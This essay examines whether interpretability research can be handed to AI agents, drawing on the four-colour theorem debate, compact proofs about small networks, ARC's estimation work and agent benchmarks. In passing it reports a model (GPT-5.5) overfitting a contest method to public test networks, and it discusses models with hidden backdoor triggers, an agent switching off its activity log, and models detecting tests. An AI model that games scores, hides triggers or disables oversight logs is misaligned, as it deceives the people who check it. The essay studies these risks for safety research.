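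Nobody had read through all of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, because a computer had checked the configurations. Mathematicians accepted that part because they believed that the machine worked and the program was correct. People support such beliefs with experience, as they would in a laboratory. Tymoczko concluded that the proof depends partly on experiment, and that anyone who calls it a proof has changed what the word means.

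To show how odd this was, Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who revere a genius called Simon. Simon's arguments eventually become too long for anyone to follow, and the Martians start accepting "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how philosophers used Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments in the dispute, and think that Wittgenstein's work dissolves some of the supposed problems.

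The main reply to Tymoczko is that human proofs also rest on trust and contain errors, as the hand-checked part of Appel and Haken's proof did. Paulson adds in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, so trusting some software is not such a big step.

Mathematicians may sometimes have to accept a result without understanding its proof. A projective plane is a geometry in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In 1989, a huge computer search showed that there is no projective plane of order 10, which would have 111 points and 111 lines. A different kind of program has since confirmed this. According to Paulson, the result is quite important in its field, but its proof is far too long for anyone to read.

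The reply works well when the issue is reliability. But surveyability means being able to see why a theorem is true as well as being able to check every step. Computers are better than people at checking steps, but they don't automatically provide that understanding. Robin Thomas admitted this in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998. He was one of the four mathematicians who had produced the improved proof a few years earlier, and he still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood".

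### Thurston and the field that emptied

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought that the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof. He thought people believed the theorem but still wanted to understand it. He compared them to people who get their first computer, print out the first 10,000 primes, and find that they didn't really want the list.

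Thurston measured progress by whether people can think about mathematics more clearly, rather than by how many theorems they have. He objected that the popular picture of mathematics doesn't explain where the questions come from. In that picture, mathematicians start from axioms and definitions, state theorems and look for proofs.

Thurston was also defending himself in the essay, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes. A year earlier, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that he had never fully published the proof of one famous insight, which had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others. He therefore had an interest in arguing that reliability comes mostly from people thinking critically about ideas, and much less from formal checking.

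The most persuasive evidence in the essay is a failure Thurston admits. As a young mathematician, Thurston proved one dramatic theorem after another about foliations (roughly, ways of dividing a space into layers). Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought interesting questions remained, but the papers were very hard to learn from, and other mathematicians wanted personal understanding and some credit, which finished answers did not give them.

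This is one person's memory, and people can leave a field for other reasons. Still, it is a close precedent for a machine that solves a field's problems faster than anyone can absorb the solutions. When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he took a different approach and sent notes on his ideas to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many of them ran seminars to work through the details.

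Thurston's confidence in human judgement seems only partly justified by one of his essay's own examples, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts believed the proof because of its main ideas before anyone could check the details, and the first version turned out to have a serious gap that took about a year to repair. Lean would have rejected that version, which the experts were too quick to believe. But the experts were right that the proof was worth another year's work, which Lean would not have shown.

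### Solving famous problems as a proxy

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, who include Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

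The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because people could rarely do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. A machine designed only to find solutions can produce one without the new idea or the years of simplifying. The signatories fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", partly because students learn by working on unsolved problems.

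The view is popular. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The International Mathematical Union had already endorsed a separate statement on AI, the Leiden Declaration. Peter Scholze, who signed the September declaration, also welcomed the Leiden one, saying that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding" (IMA, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*).

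Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, supports the point about learning with a childhood memory. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, by looking at the differences between them:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
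- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

In the same way, repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). Playing with the numbers did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped Gowers understand the topic much better when it came up in class years later. A child who could get the proof from a machine might never have played with the numbers.

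Gowers refused to sign because the declaration treats understanding as the right goal for everyone. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Others solve problems mainly in order to understand, and Gowers thinks mathematics has been better off with both kinds of mathematician.

The two responses in Proofs and Prompts are more critical. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. For example, no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks formally verified machine proofs just add to the toolkit. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but thinks it strange to blame machines for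 producing so many results when universities and journals have rewarded output for decades.

Nguyen is right that nobody understands everything they use, but a mathematician who relies on a colleague's theorem can usually find someone who understands it. With a machine's proof, there may be no such person. Cohn compares two cases in which people did the work. Shinichi Mochizuki published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, but most mathematicians have been unable to follow it. Even if it is valid, it has had little effect on anyone else's work. Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's problem, which Cohn had worked on for years. Others could use her method at once, and within about a week she, Cohn and three colleagues had solved the problem in dimension 24 as well.

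### What Gonthier learned by satisfying Coq

Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem is good evidence that formal proof and understanding can go together. He began the project mainly to see what the proof assistant Coq could do, and was surprised to find new mathematics.

Most accounts of the theorem rely on pictures at some point. For instance, everyone can see that a closed loop separates its inside from its outside. Coq can't look at pictures, so Gonthier used hypermaps. A *hypermap* is a finite set of points, called darts, with three functions that lead from dart to dart around an edge, a corner or a region. In an ordinary map there is one dart for each corner of each region. Gonthier calls a hypermap planar if

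E + N + F = D + 2C

where E, N and F count the edges, corners and regions, D counts the darts, and C counts the separate pieces. A cube has 24 darts and is in one piece, and 12 + 8 + 6 is indeed 24 + 2. In an ordinary map each edge has two darts, so D = 2E, and for a map in one piece the formula becomes Euler's N − E + F = 2.

Gonthier still needed something to replace the picture of the loop. He defined a hypermap as planar exactly when it contains no path of one particular kind. As far as he knew, this definition was new. He called formal proof a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works", because people have to find every symmetry and simplification to cope with the detail.

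But Gonthier's team had to understand the proof only because they were writing it in Coq themselves. Their insight came from years of tedious work of a kind that AI can now do in as little as a day. A person could then accept that a proof is correct without noticing any of its structure. AI can also help people who want to learn, and Matt Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports using it to understand mathematical ideas better. People now have to choose to seek that understanding, whereas Gonthier's team could not have finished without it.

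### A verdict on a network, or an understanding of it

How the mathematicians' argument applies to an interpretability result depends on what the result is for. A company about to release a model may need only a verdict, such as whether the model contains a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave), but a researcher deciding what to investigate next needs to understand the network.

A verdict has to be reliable, but it doesn't have to give anyone insight. Two recent methods, Predictive Concept Decoders (Huang and colleagues) and Activation Oracles (Karvonen and colleagues), come close to this approach. In both, a second model learns to answer questions about a network's internal activity. A Predictive Concept Decoder compresses the activity into 16 concepts and has to predict the network's behaviour from those alone. Fazl Barez writes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model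 Auditing and Control* that both groups treat interpretability as a prediction problem and judge their systems by performance.

For this purpose, people can delegate the middle five of the seven steps of research, from defining the hypothesis space to interpreting the results. They still choose the question and set the standard for accepting an answer. For backdoors, that standard would include how many the method is allowed to miss.

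Barez wants people to keep more than that. In Barez's plan, which is still a research agenda, an explanation is good if it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong, even if the expert doesn't know how the network works. Suppose a medical model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. If the explanation includes this assumption, a family doctor may see that it doesn't fit this patient. An agent then locates the faulty association, corrects it and checks for side effects. The agent does nearly all the work on the network, while the doctor raises the question and judges the explanation.

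Another of Barez's examples supports the case for human understanding more strongly than it was meant to. A model diagnoses a lung infection in a patient who has a cough and shortness of breath and has just taken a long flight. The imagined system reports that the model neglected the flight and so overlooked jet lag, which Barez considers more likely. But breathlessness after a long flight is also a warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, which can kill. A system that only had to choose between infection and jet lag could do so very reliably and never mention the clot. Someone who knows medicine would notice that the clot was missing from the options.

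Been Kim and colleagues argue for understanding more directly in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They want models to act like teachers, whose success depends on how much the student understands. They concede that this is less suitable for high-stakes safety checks on a model that may be deceptive, so they also separate helping people understand models from checking models for safety.

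Kim and colleagues mainly want to improve people's mental models of AI. It is mathematicians like Thurston and Cohn who claim that people need understanding to choose the next question, but GPT-2 small's backup heads suggest that this holds for networks too. Suppose someone asks which heads the network needs to complete the Mary sentence, and a machine answers by removing them one at a time. Its measurements could all be correct and still mislead, because the question doesn't account for backup heads. A person who knows about backup heads would ask what happens when several heads are missing at once.

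For this purpose, people can delegate running the tests and much of the proposing of hypotheses and designing of experiments. They still have to choose the question and the hypothesis space, interpret the results and make the final judgement, so delegation saves them much less time. Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities that a single mathematician, a whole community or a neural network could have, which leaves open whether people will always have to do this work. If an agent were better than people at spotting badly posed questions, there would be less reason to keep people at that step, though they would still have to understand enough to decide what they want from AI.

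Understanding may also matter more for reliability in interpretability than in mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn suggested something similar in their reply to Thurston, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, saying that his analysis may apply better to other sciences, whose tools for establishing reliability are weaker. Mathematicians can use Lean to find a wrong sign, but interpretability researchers have no comparable tool, so a person who understands the network is one of the few checks they have.

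A safety verdict therefore also depends on someone's understanding. A company that assumed a backdoor must sit in a single component could test every component, get a correct "no" each time, and still release a dangerous model. But it wouldn't need a new team to understand every model. A few researchers could study some networks closely enough to learn what to ask, then use machines to answer those questions about thousands of others, as long as they kept checking that the questions still suited newer models.

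## Can a claim about a neural network be stated precisely enough to check?

Machines can reliably answer questions about thousands of networks only if people first state the questions in a form that a program can check. The claim "This head copies names" is too vague for a checker like Lean's kernel because it doesn't specify which names, which sentences, how often the copying has to work or what would count as a failure. If researchers can fill in those details, interpretability could adopt the arrangement used in mathematics, where an agent can search by any method and people trust only the final check. Otherwise, people will have to judge the explanations themselves.

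### Three versions of one claim

The simplest way to make the claim exact is to state it as a count. For example, it could say that in a list of 1,000 sentences, when head 9.9 puts more than half its weight on a name, that name gets the highest score at least 95% of the time. Any two people who check this will get the same answer. But this claim could be true even if the head's output had no effect, because other heads might supply the name.

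Activation patching tests whether the head's output affects the model's scores. For each sentence, it replaces that output with the one the head produces when "Anna" takes the place of "Mary". The claim is now that this raises the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Mary" by at least 1 on average. But an average rise of 1 could come from a rise of 2 in half the sentences and none in the rest, and the claim doesn't cover sentences outside the list. The threshold of 1 is also arbitrary.

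A stricter version removes the average and the threshold. Let c(a, b) be the amount by which the head raises the score of word b when it puts all its weight on name a. The claim is that

c(a, a) > c(a, b)

for every name a on a list and every other word b. A program could check every pair. However, this version ignores nearly everything around the head, including whether it puts its weight on the right name and what layers 10 and 11 do with its output. In GPT-2 small, c(a, b) isn't even a fixed number, because by layer 9 the earlier layers have changed the list of numbers for "Mary" in a way that depends on the sentence.

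People who say that a head copies names usually mean that copying names is the head's purpose, and none of the three versions captures that.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes claims about whole circuits exact in a similar way. Its algorithms find circuits in image-recognition networks and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network for every image in a continuous region, such as all slight variations on one photograph. Closeness between images has a natural meaning because brightness varies smoothly, but it is much less clear what closeness between sentences would mean.

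### Proving that a network picks the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small networks, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer, one attention head, no blocks of neurons and about 8,300 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible sequences.

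According to the team, the head puts more weight on larger numbers and copies the numbers it puts weight on. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 49, the head gives 50 about 3.4 times as much weight as 49, and gives 12 and 7 almost none. In this network, c(a, b) is close to a fixed number, and c(a, a) is the largest value for all but the smallest six or seven numbers. Those exceptions matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

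Gross and colleagues then used the explanation to prove a lower bound on accuracy, a number b for which

share of all sequences the network gets right ≥ b

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates b from the network's parameters. The other is a mathematical argument that b can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the parameters are. People only have to check the argument once, and can then run the program on as many networks as they like.

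The team judged each proof by its length, meaning the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate b, and by how close b comes to the true accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about the network can still get a perfect bound by running it on all 16.8 million sequences. Someone who understands it should be able to get a good bound with much less work. The team tried 102 strategies: brute force, one "cubic" proof and 100 shorter ones. These three are typical:

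| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's parts can be analysed separately, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, numbers well below the largest get very little weight | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof has to consider on the order of 64³ cases (about 260,000) instead of 64⁴ because of a property of networks of this type. If the network is right for every sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, then it is also right when the remaining places hold two different numbers.

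Shorter proofs used more of the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be better when the network fitted the explanation more closely. This helps in judging an agent's work, because a wrong explanation leads to a poor bound however well the agent writes it up. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. A verifier program receives the explanation and the network, and the grade depends on what the program can guarantee.

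The team could not shorten the copying part of the proof much. They had confirmed that the head copies by working out all 4,096 values of c(a, b), but they didn't know how it passes 64 different numbers through lists only 32 entries long. So even for this tiny network, researchers could state exactly that the head copies, and check it, without understanding how.

### Errors that add up

Activation patching replaces what an explanation leaves out with an ordinary output, but a proof must allow for the most damaging output possible. At one point, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine the head's weights. The real error was small, but when they assumed that the separate errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger and the proof became useless. Some of their valid proofs guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%, while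 random guessing would achieve 1.6%.

This gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the latest attempt to extend the method, gives the rule for how the error bound grows from one layer to the next:

error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n − 1) + new error in layer n

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of a single layer. In practice many of the errors may cancel, but a proof can rely on that only if someone can explain why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation.

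The 2026 work also aims to remove the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It gives a general recipe for turning a *crosscoder* into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers at once with a single set of features. The main test was on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2 small. The bounds are informative within single blocks of neurons but guarantee nothing about the whole model.

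The attempt did produce a useful measure of how much features interfere with each other. When the researchers trained a crosscoder to keep interference low, they could discard all but the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer and still preserve 63% of the crosscoder's performance there, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The trade-off between low interference and an accurate description of the model's activity was much the same in TinyStories-124M and the Pythia family of language models, across three orders of magnitude in size. In a version of the 33-million-parameter model with a hidden trigger word, features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it. This is a promising lead for finding backdoors, but it is ordinary evidence rather than a guarantee.

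The main problem is that researchers lack a way to turn an explanation of a large network into a meaningful theorem about it. They already have a way to check proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) lets people define a neural network in Lean, run it and prove things about it from the same definition, although they still have to trust the fast numerical code that runs it.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

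The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 work on compact proofs, now aims for something weaker than proof. It wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters, treating the parts nobody has explained as unrelated noise until someone finds a pattern in them. This avoids assuming the worst about them, but the estimate can be wrong.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for researchers to explain, defines what it means to fully understand a network. An explanation is an estimate of how well the network performs, calculated without running it on examples. ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting *surprise* in bits. A check that would come out right by chance half the time adds one bit. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into it.

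One network in the collection has ten parameters and is trained to give the position of the smaller of two numbers. To explain it, ARC checks the signs and rough sizes of the parameters (14 bits), compares some coefficients (4 bits), and confirms that two pairs of coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits). ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did. The explanation predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate.

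The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Researchers worked out what several of its neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number before the latest. They used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, while the trained one is right 95.3% of the time. But they can't yet estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as they can by running it on random inputs, so by ARC's standard they don't understand it.

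### Scoring methods on tasks they have not seen

ARC is looking for a general definition of a good explanation. A proposal from 2025 for automating interpretability research does without one and scores methods by how useful they are. An AI agent invents an interpretability method and runs it once on a network to produce a stored description, which could be a list of features or something quite different. A second agent then uses the description to predict facts about the network's behaviour, on tasks that the first agent never saw. The reward depends on how much the description helps:

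R = average over unseen tasks of r(accuracy gained, computation saved)

Here r is a scoring rule for each task, and both quantities compare the second agent's work with and without the description.

For instance, one task might be to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the network's success. Finding the true answer takes many runs with different examples left out, but researchers only have to do this once to score any number of methods. Other tasks are to predict which of several texts would improve the network most as training data, or at which word of an answer the network becomes 90% confident of its conclusion.

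The proposal depends on three claims:

1. Good interpretability methods would help an agent make such predictions more efficiently than studying the network's behaviour alone.
2. People can assemble a suitable set of tasks now, without any further progress in interpretability. About 25 might be enough.
3. AI systems that optimise the reward will discover useful new methods, as they do on other research problems with a clear score.

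*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first claim. It shows that a calculation from a network's parameters can estimate its average output more efficiently than running it on random inputs. But the networks were wide, with random rather than trained parameters, and the method breaks down as networks get deeper. Trained networks are still too hard, even ARC's with only 432 parameters.

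The second claim looks reasonable, since it's easy to think of more tasks like these. Competitions already use a similar format. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), teams submit programs, and the organisers run them offline on hidden problems, with an hour of computing for each.

The third claim is the most doubtful if the aim is understanding. The proposal's author gave a 40% chance to outcomes in which the winning methods fully or substantially explain how the network works. He or she gave another 40% to outcomes in which the winning methods are a collection of task-specific tools with no systematic insight, or in which optimising behaviour directly works better than interpretability. In those cases, scores could rise while people learned little about the network.

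The author also doubts that the method would reveal a long-term goal. Suppose every task involves short texts, but a model is pursuing a goal that takes ten times as long to reach. A description that predicts the model's short-range behaviour very well might leave out that goal, because the goal never affected the score. Researchers couldn't simply add "is this model scheming?" to the tasks, because they would need another AI to judge the answers, and agents optimising the reward would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

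### Is it the right specification?

After Gonthier proved that his checking program met its specification, he still had to check that the specification was right. He did this by making each intermediate statement support the next. The specification is easier to check for the small network that picks the largest number, because anyone can read "outputs the largest of four numbers" and agree that it describes the task.

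But average accuracy is a poor specification for safety, even here. The cubic proof's guarantee of 95.3% would still hold if the network were wrong on nearly 790,000 sequences, so it could not rule out a backdoor triggered by just one. For language models, there is also no way to define the right answer to every prompt. The 2026 work on crosscoders uses the model's error in predicting the text of a dataset, which is exact but isn't what people worry about. Gross and colleagues note that their theorem can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification", but nobody has one for honesty or for respecting human control.

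The same gap exists in ARC's larger plan, which is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good the outcomes are, and calls this function the most neglected part of the plan. The researcher also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but says nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture.

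The unseen tasks in the 2025 proposal partly substitute for Gonthier's chain of statements, because if one task is badly chosen, the others still reward the right things. This doesn't help if all the tasks share a flaw, such as short texts. The proposal also doesn't test whether doing well on 25 prediction tasks amounts to knowing what a network does.

### What a score leaves out

ARC has run a contest that shows how contestants can score well without understanding the networks. They write programs that estimate the average output of random networks from their parameters, within a fixed amount of computation. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, ranks entries by their error, with a discount for using less than the allowed computation. Final rankings depend on networks that nobody has seen before. The task is exactly specified, and ARC encouraged contestants to use AI, partly to see how far it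 can get on a well-defined measure.

One contestant, whose AI models did nearly all the research, noticed a sudden improvement and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the method to the public test networks. The final round uses new networks, so it should catch this, but it can't catch a method that scores well and explains nothing. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one contestant looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a published description. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside separate prizes for the method that "most improves our understanding". ARC awards these at its own discretion, and is less interested in entries that rely heavily on random sampling or on AI-written code that nobody can decipher. So even with an exact score, people still have to judge whether they have learned anything.

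A score can also miss real understanding. Researchers learned enough about the neurons in the 432-parameter network to build a better network, but their findings don't count towards ARC's measure until somebody turns them into an efficient estimate.

Someone who knows what a network does can also answer questions that nobody thought of when choosing the measure, such as questions about GPT-2 small's backup heads. Barez similarly objects that a system trained to predict accurately might produce explanations that sound right but don't help experts catch mistakes. Barez's own test is whether experts do catch mistakes. This is closer to what people want but still a substitute for it, and the result depends on which mistakes the researchers include.

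For these reasons, we shouldn't call a high score understanding, but we can still use scores. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a researcher credits the organisation's fastest progress since 2022 mostly to adopting the concrete goal of doing better than random sampling. ARC would have learned less from a vague goal, because it would have been harder to fail at.

### What would settle it

The best evidence would be a precise property that people accept as relevant to safety and that someone can check on a model in current use. An easier first test is ARC's open challenge to match random sampling on its 432-parameter network. A harder one would be to predict how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director points out that people can measure this rate but can't work it out from how the model operates. Doing so would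 have no direct bearing on safety, but it would show that explanations can support exact claims about a large model. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and sees a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months if the approach fails.

For safety, the property could be quite narrow. Suppose an AI agent works on a company's computers while another program logs everything it does. A few lines of code can detect whether the agent has switched off the log. The claim to check would be

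P(agent switches off the log) < 1 in 1,000,000

over a stated range of tasks. People could read this and agree that it matters, although it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. They would have to learn the range of tasks from real examples. The ARC researcher thinks this is acceptable, because nothing has shaped the tasks to fool anyone, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good.

Testing the claim to the usual 95% confidence by running the agent would take about three million runs with no failures, and the result would mean little if the agent could tell it was being tested. A method that works from the model's parameters might avoid both problems. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that such methods have outperformed simple sampling at estimating rare outputs. To test such a method here, researchers could plant triggers that make some copies of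 the model switch off the log at known rates, leave other copies unchanged, and ask for an estimate for each copy without revealing which copies have triggers. If the estimates were right for kinds of trigger that the method's developers had never seen, people could start to rely on the method for this one property.

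## Do the available tests show when an interpretability agent is right?

Nobody can yet state most claims about a language model precisely enough to prove them, so people have to test an agent's explanations. Biologists can't prove most of their claims either, so they rely on cases with known answers, direct tests of the claimed cause, and null models. Interpretability researchers have tried all three, either on agents or on the tools that agents use.

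### Rediscovering circuits that are already in print

Biology's best-known example of testing against known answers is CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, or will soon measure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the experiments, and most biologists accepted that it worked.

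They had good reason to, because nobody could look up the answers, no team could quietly drop the proteins it had got wrong, and the answers came from instruments rather than somebody else's interpretation.

The nearest equivalent for an interpretability agent is rediscovering a circuit that people have already explained. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent six such circuits to find. Two handle the Mary sentences, one in GPT-2 small and the other in Pythia-160M, another small model. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, name the colours of objects and track which object is in which box. Over a total of 6,382 tool calls, the agent produced explanations that agreed fairly well with the published ones, though seldom for every component.

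But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of experimental results for each component and asked for an explanation in a single pass, without running more experiments. Haklay and colleagues think the agent still did better research in ways their scoring could not measure. For instance, the agent checked whether a head that handles people's names also works for "the company" and "the client". They may be right, but if the extra experiments made the explanations more accurate, some of the gain should have shown up in the scores.

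Memory could also explain the tie, since Claude could recite the Mary circuit without any experiments. It had not mentioned recognising the task while working on it, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so readers of the reports would have had little reason to suspect recall. The single-pass system did use a published term once, when it described head 9.9 as a "name mover". For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude could guess something close to the published answer.

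To find out whether the experiments mattered at all, the researchers corrupted them. They shuffled each result at random and blended the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so Claude was using the experiments. If it were only reciting from memory, its accuracy should have stayed high even at α = 1, where nothing real is left. Accuracy hardly fell up to 0.7, which could be due to memory, but Claude could also have been detecting the real pattern in the blended results. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and two other words 0.1 each. At α = 0.7, the blended result for one sentence may well favour the wrong word. But if the shuffles differ between sentences, "Mary" still averages 0.47 and the others 0.26, so the pattern is detectable across enough sentences.

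This experiment can't show whether Claude would have reached the same explanations if it hadn't read the paper. Remembering the answer makes weak evidence much easier to interpret, so the agent's score on the Mary circuit is poor evidence of how it would do on a new circuit.

The answer key also has problems. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it puts its weight on the word just before. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous word got the most weight in only 42% of them. The label came from the Mary sentences and may fit better there, but an agent that described this head accurately could still have lost marks. CASP's organisers have much less of this problem because laboratories can measure a protein's shape.

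A CASP for circuits would need people to explain new circuits and keep the explanations secret until the agents had answered. This is possible but slow, because explaining one circuit usually takes several researchers a long time. It is quicker to build test data from invented features, so that the right answer is known from the start. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this method to test sparse autoencoders, which many agents depend on. They invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the numbers, which researchers would normally take as a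 good sign. An agent that searches a sparse autoencoder's features for a rare concept may therefore be looking for one that the autoencoder never recovered.

### Scoring a grouping without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the network's output. They swapped the parts of two heads that set the weights, then the parts that determine what information the heads take, and each time measured how much the network's next-word probabilities changed on 40 examples. They defined the distance between the heads as the average of the two results.

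The agent sorts heads into groups by function, and heads in a good group should be close to each other. For each head,

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the rest of its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. A score of 0.2 means that the head is 20% closer to its own group. Random groupings score below zero, because with several other groups to choose from, one of them usually happens to be closer.

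| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary sentences, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary sentences, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems scored higher than random grouping on every circuit, and the experts' published groups mostly scored higher than both, but for coloured objects the published groups are barely coherent. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree better with the published ones, so the measure could help people choose between several runs of an agent. There was no such relation in Pythia-160M.

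The measure scores only how the agent groups the heads. A group gets the same score whether the agent says its heads copy names or identify the recipient, so the measure could not settle the disagreement about head 9.9. Swapping two heads that barely affect the task also changes very little, which could make unrelated heads look alike.

### Finding a feature, then steering with it

We might learn more from a direct test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, cats or tax filings. For each concept, the agent had to submit the best-matching feature among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model. To find it, the agent could write texts and see which features they activated. People had already picked a reference feature for each concept.

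Two of the scores matter most here. *Selectivity* uses texts the agent never saw. If A is the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a control text does, then

selectivity = 100 × (2A − 1)

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation 100. For *steering*, GPT-4o rated how strongly the concept appeared in the steered model's output, from 0 to 4:

steering = 100 × (rating with the feature − rating without it) / 4

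The rating "without it" is the higher of two ratings, one for the unsteered model and one for the model steered in a random direction. The random direction serves as a control, because steering a network hard in any direction changes what it writes.

| | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.91 (best agent) | 30.26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.11 | 31.47 (best agent) |

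The agents came close to the experts on selectivity, although Kimi K3's features misordered roughly 3.5% of text pairs, compared with 0.5% for the reference features. The best agent scored little more than half the reference score on steering.

Adam's candidate genes also had an indirect test, the growth curves, and a direct one, the enzyme assays. Odd growth suggested that a gene mattered, just as a feature's activation on Portuguese text suggests that the feature has something to do with Portuguese. Steering is the direct test for a feature, because it checks whether the feature can make the model produce Portuguese. All three of Adam's candidates passed the enzyme assays, whereas many of the agents' features had little effect when steered.

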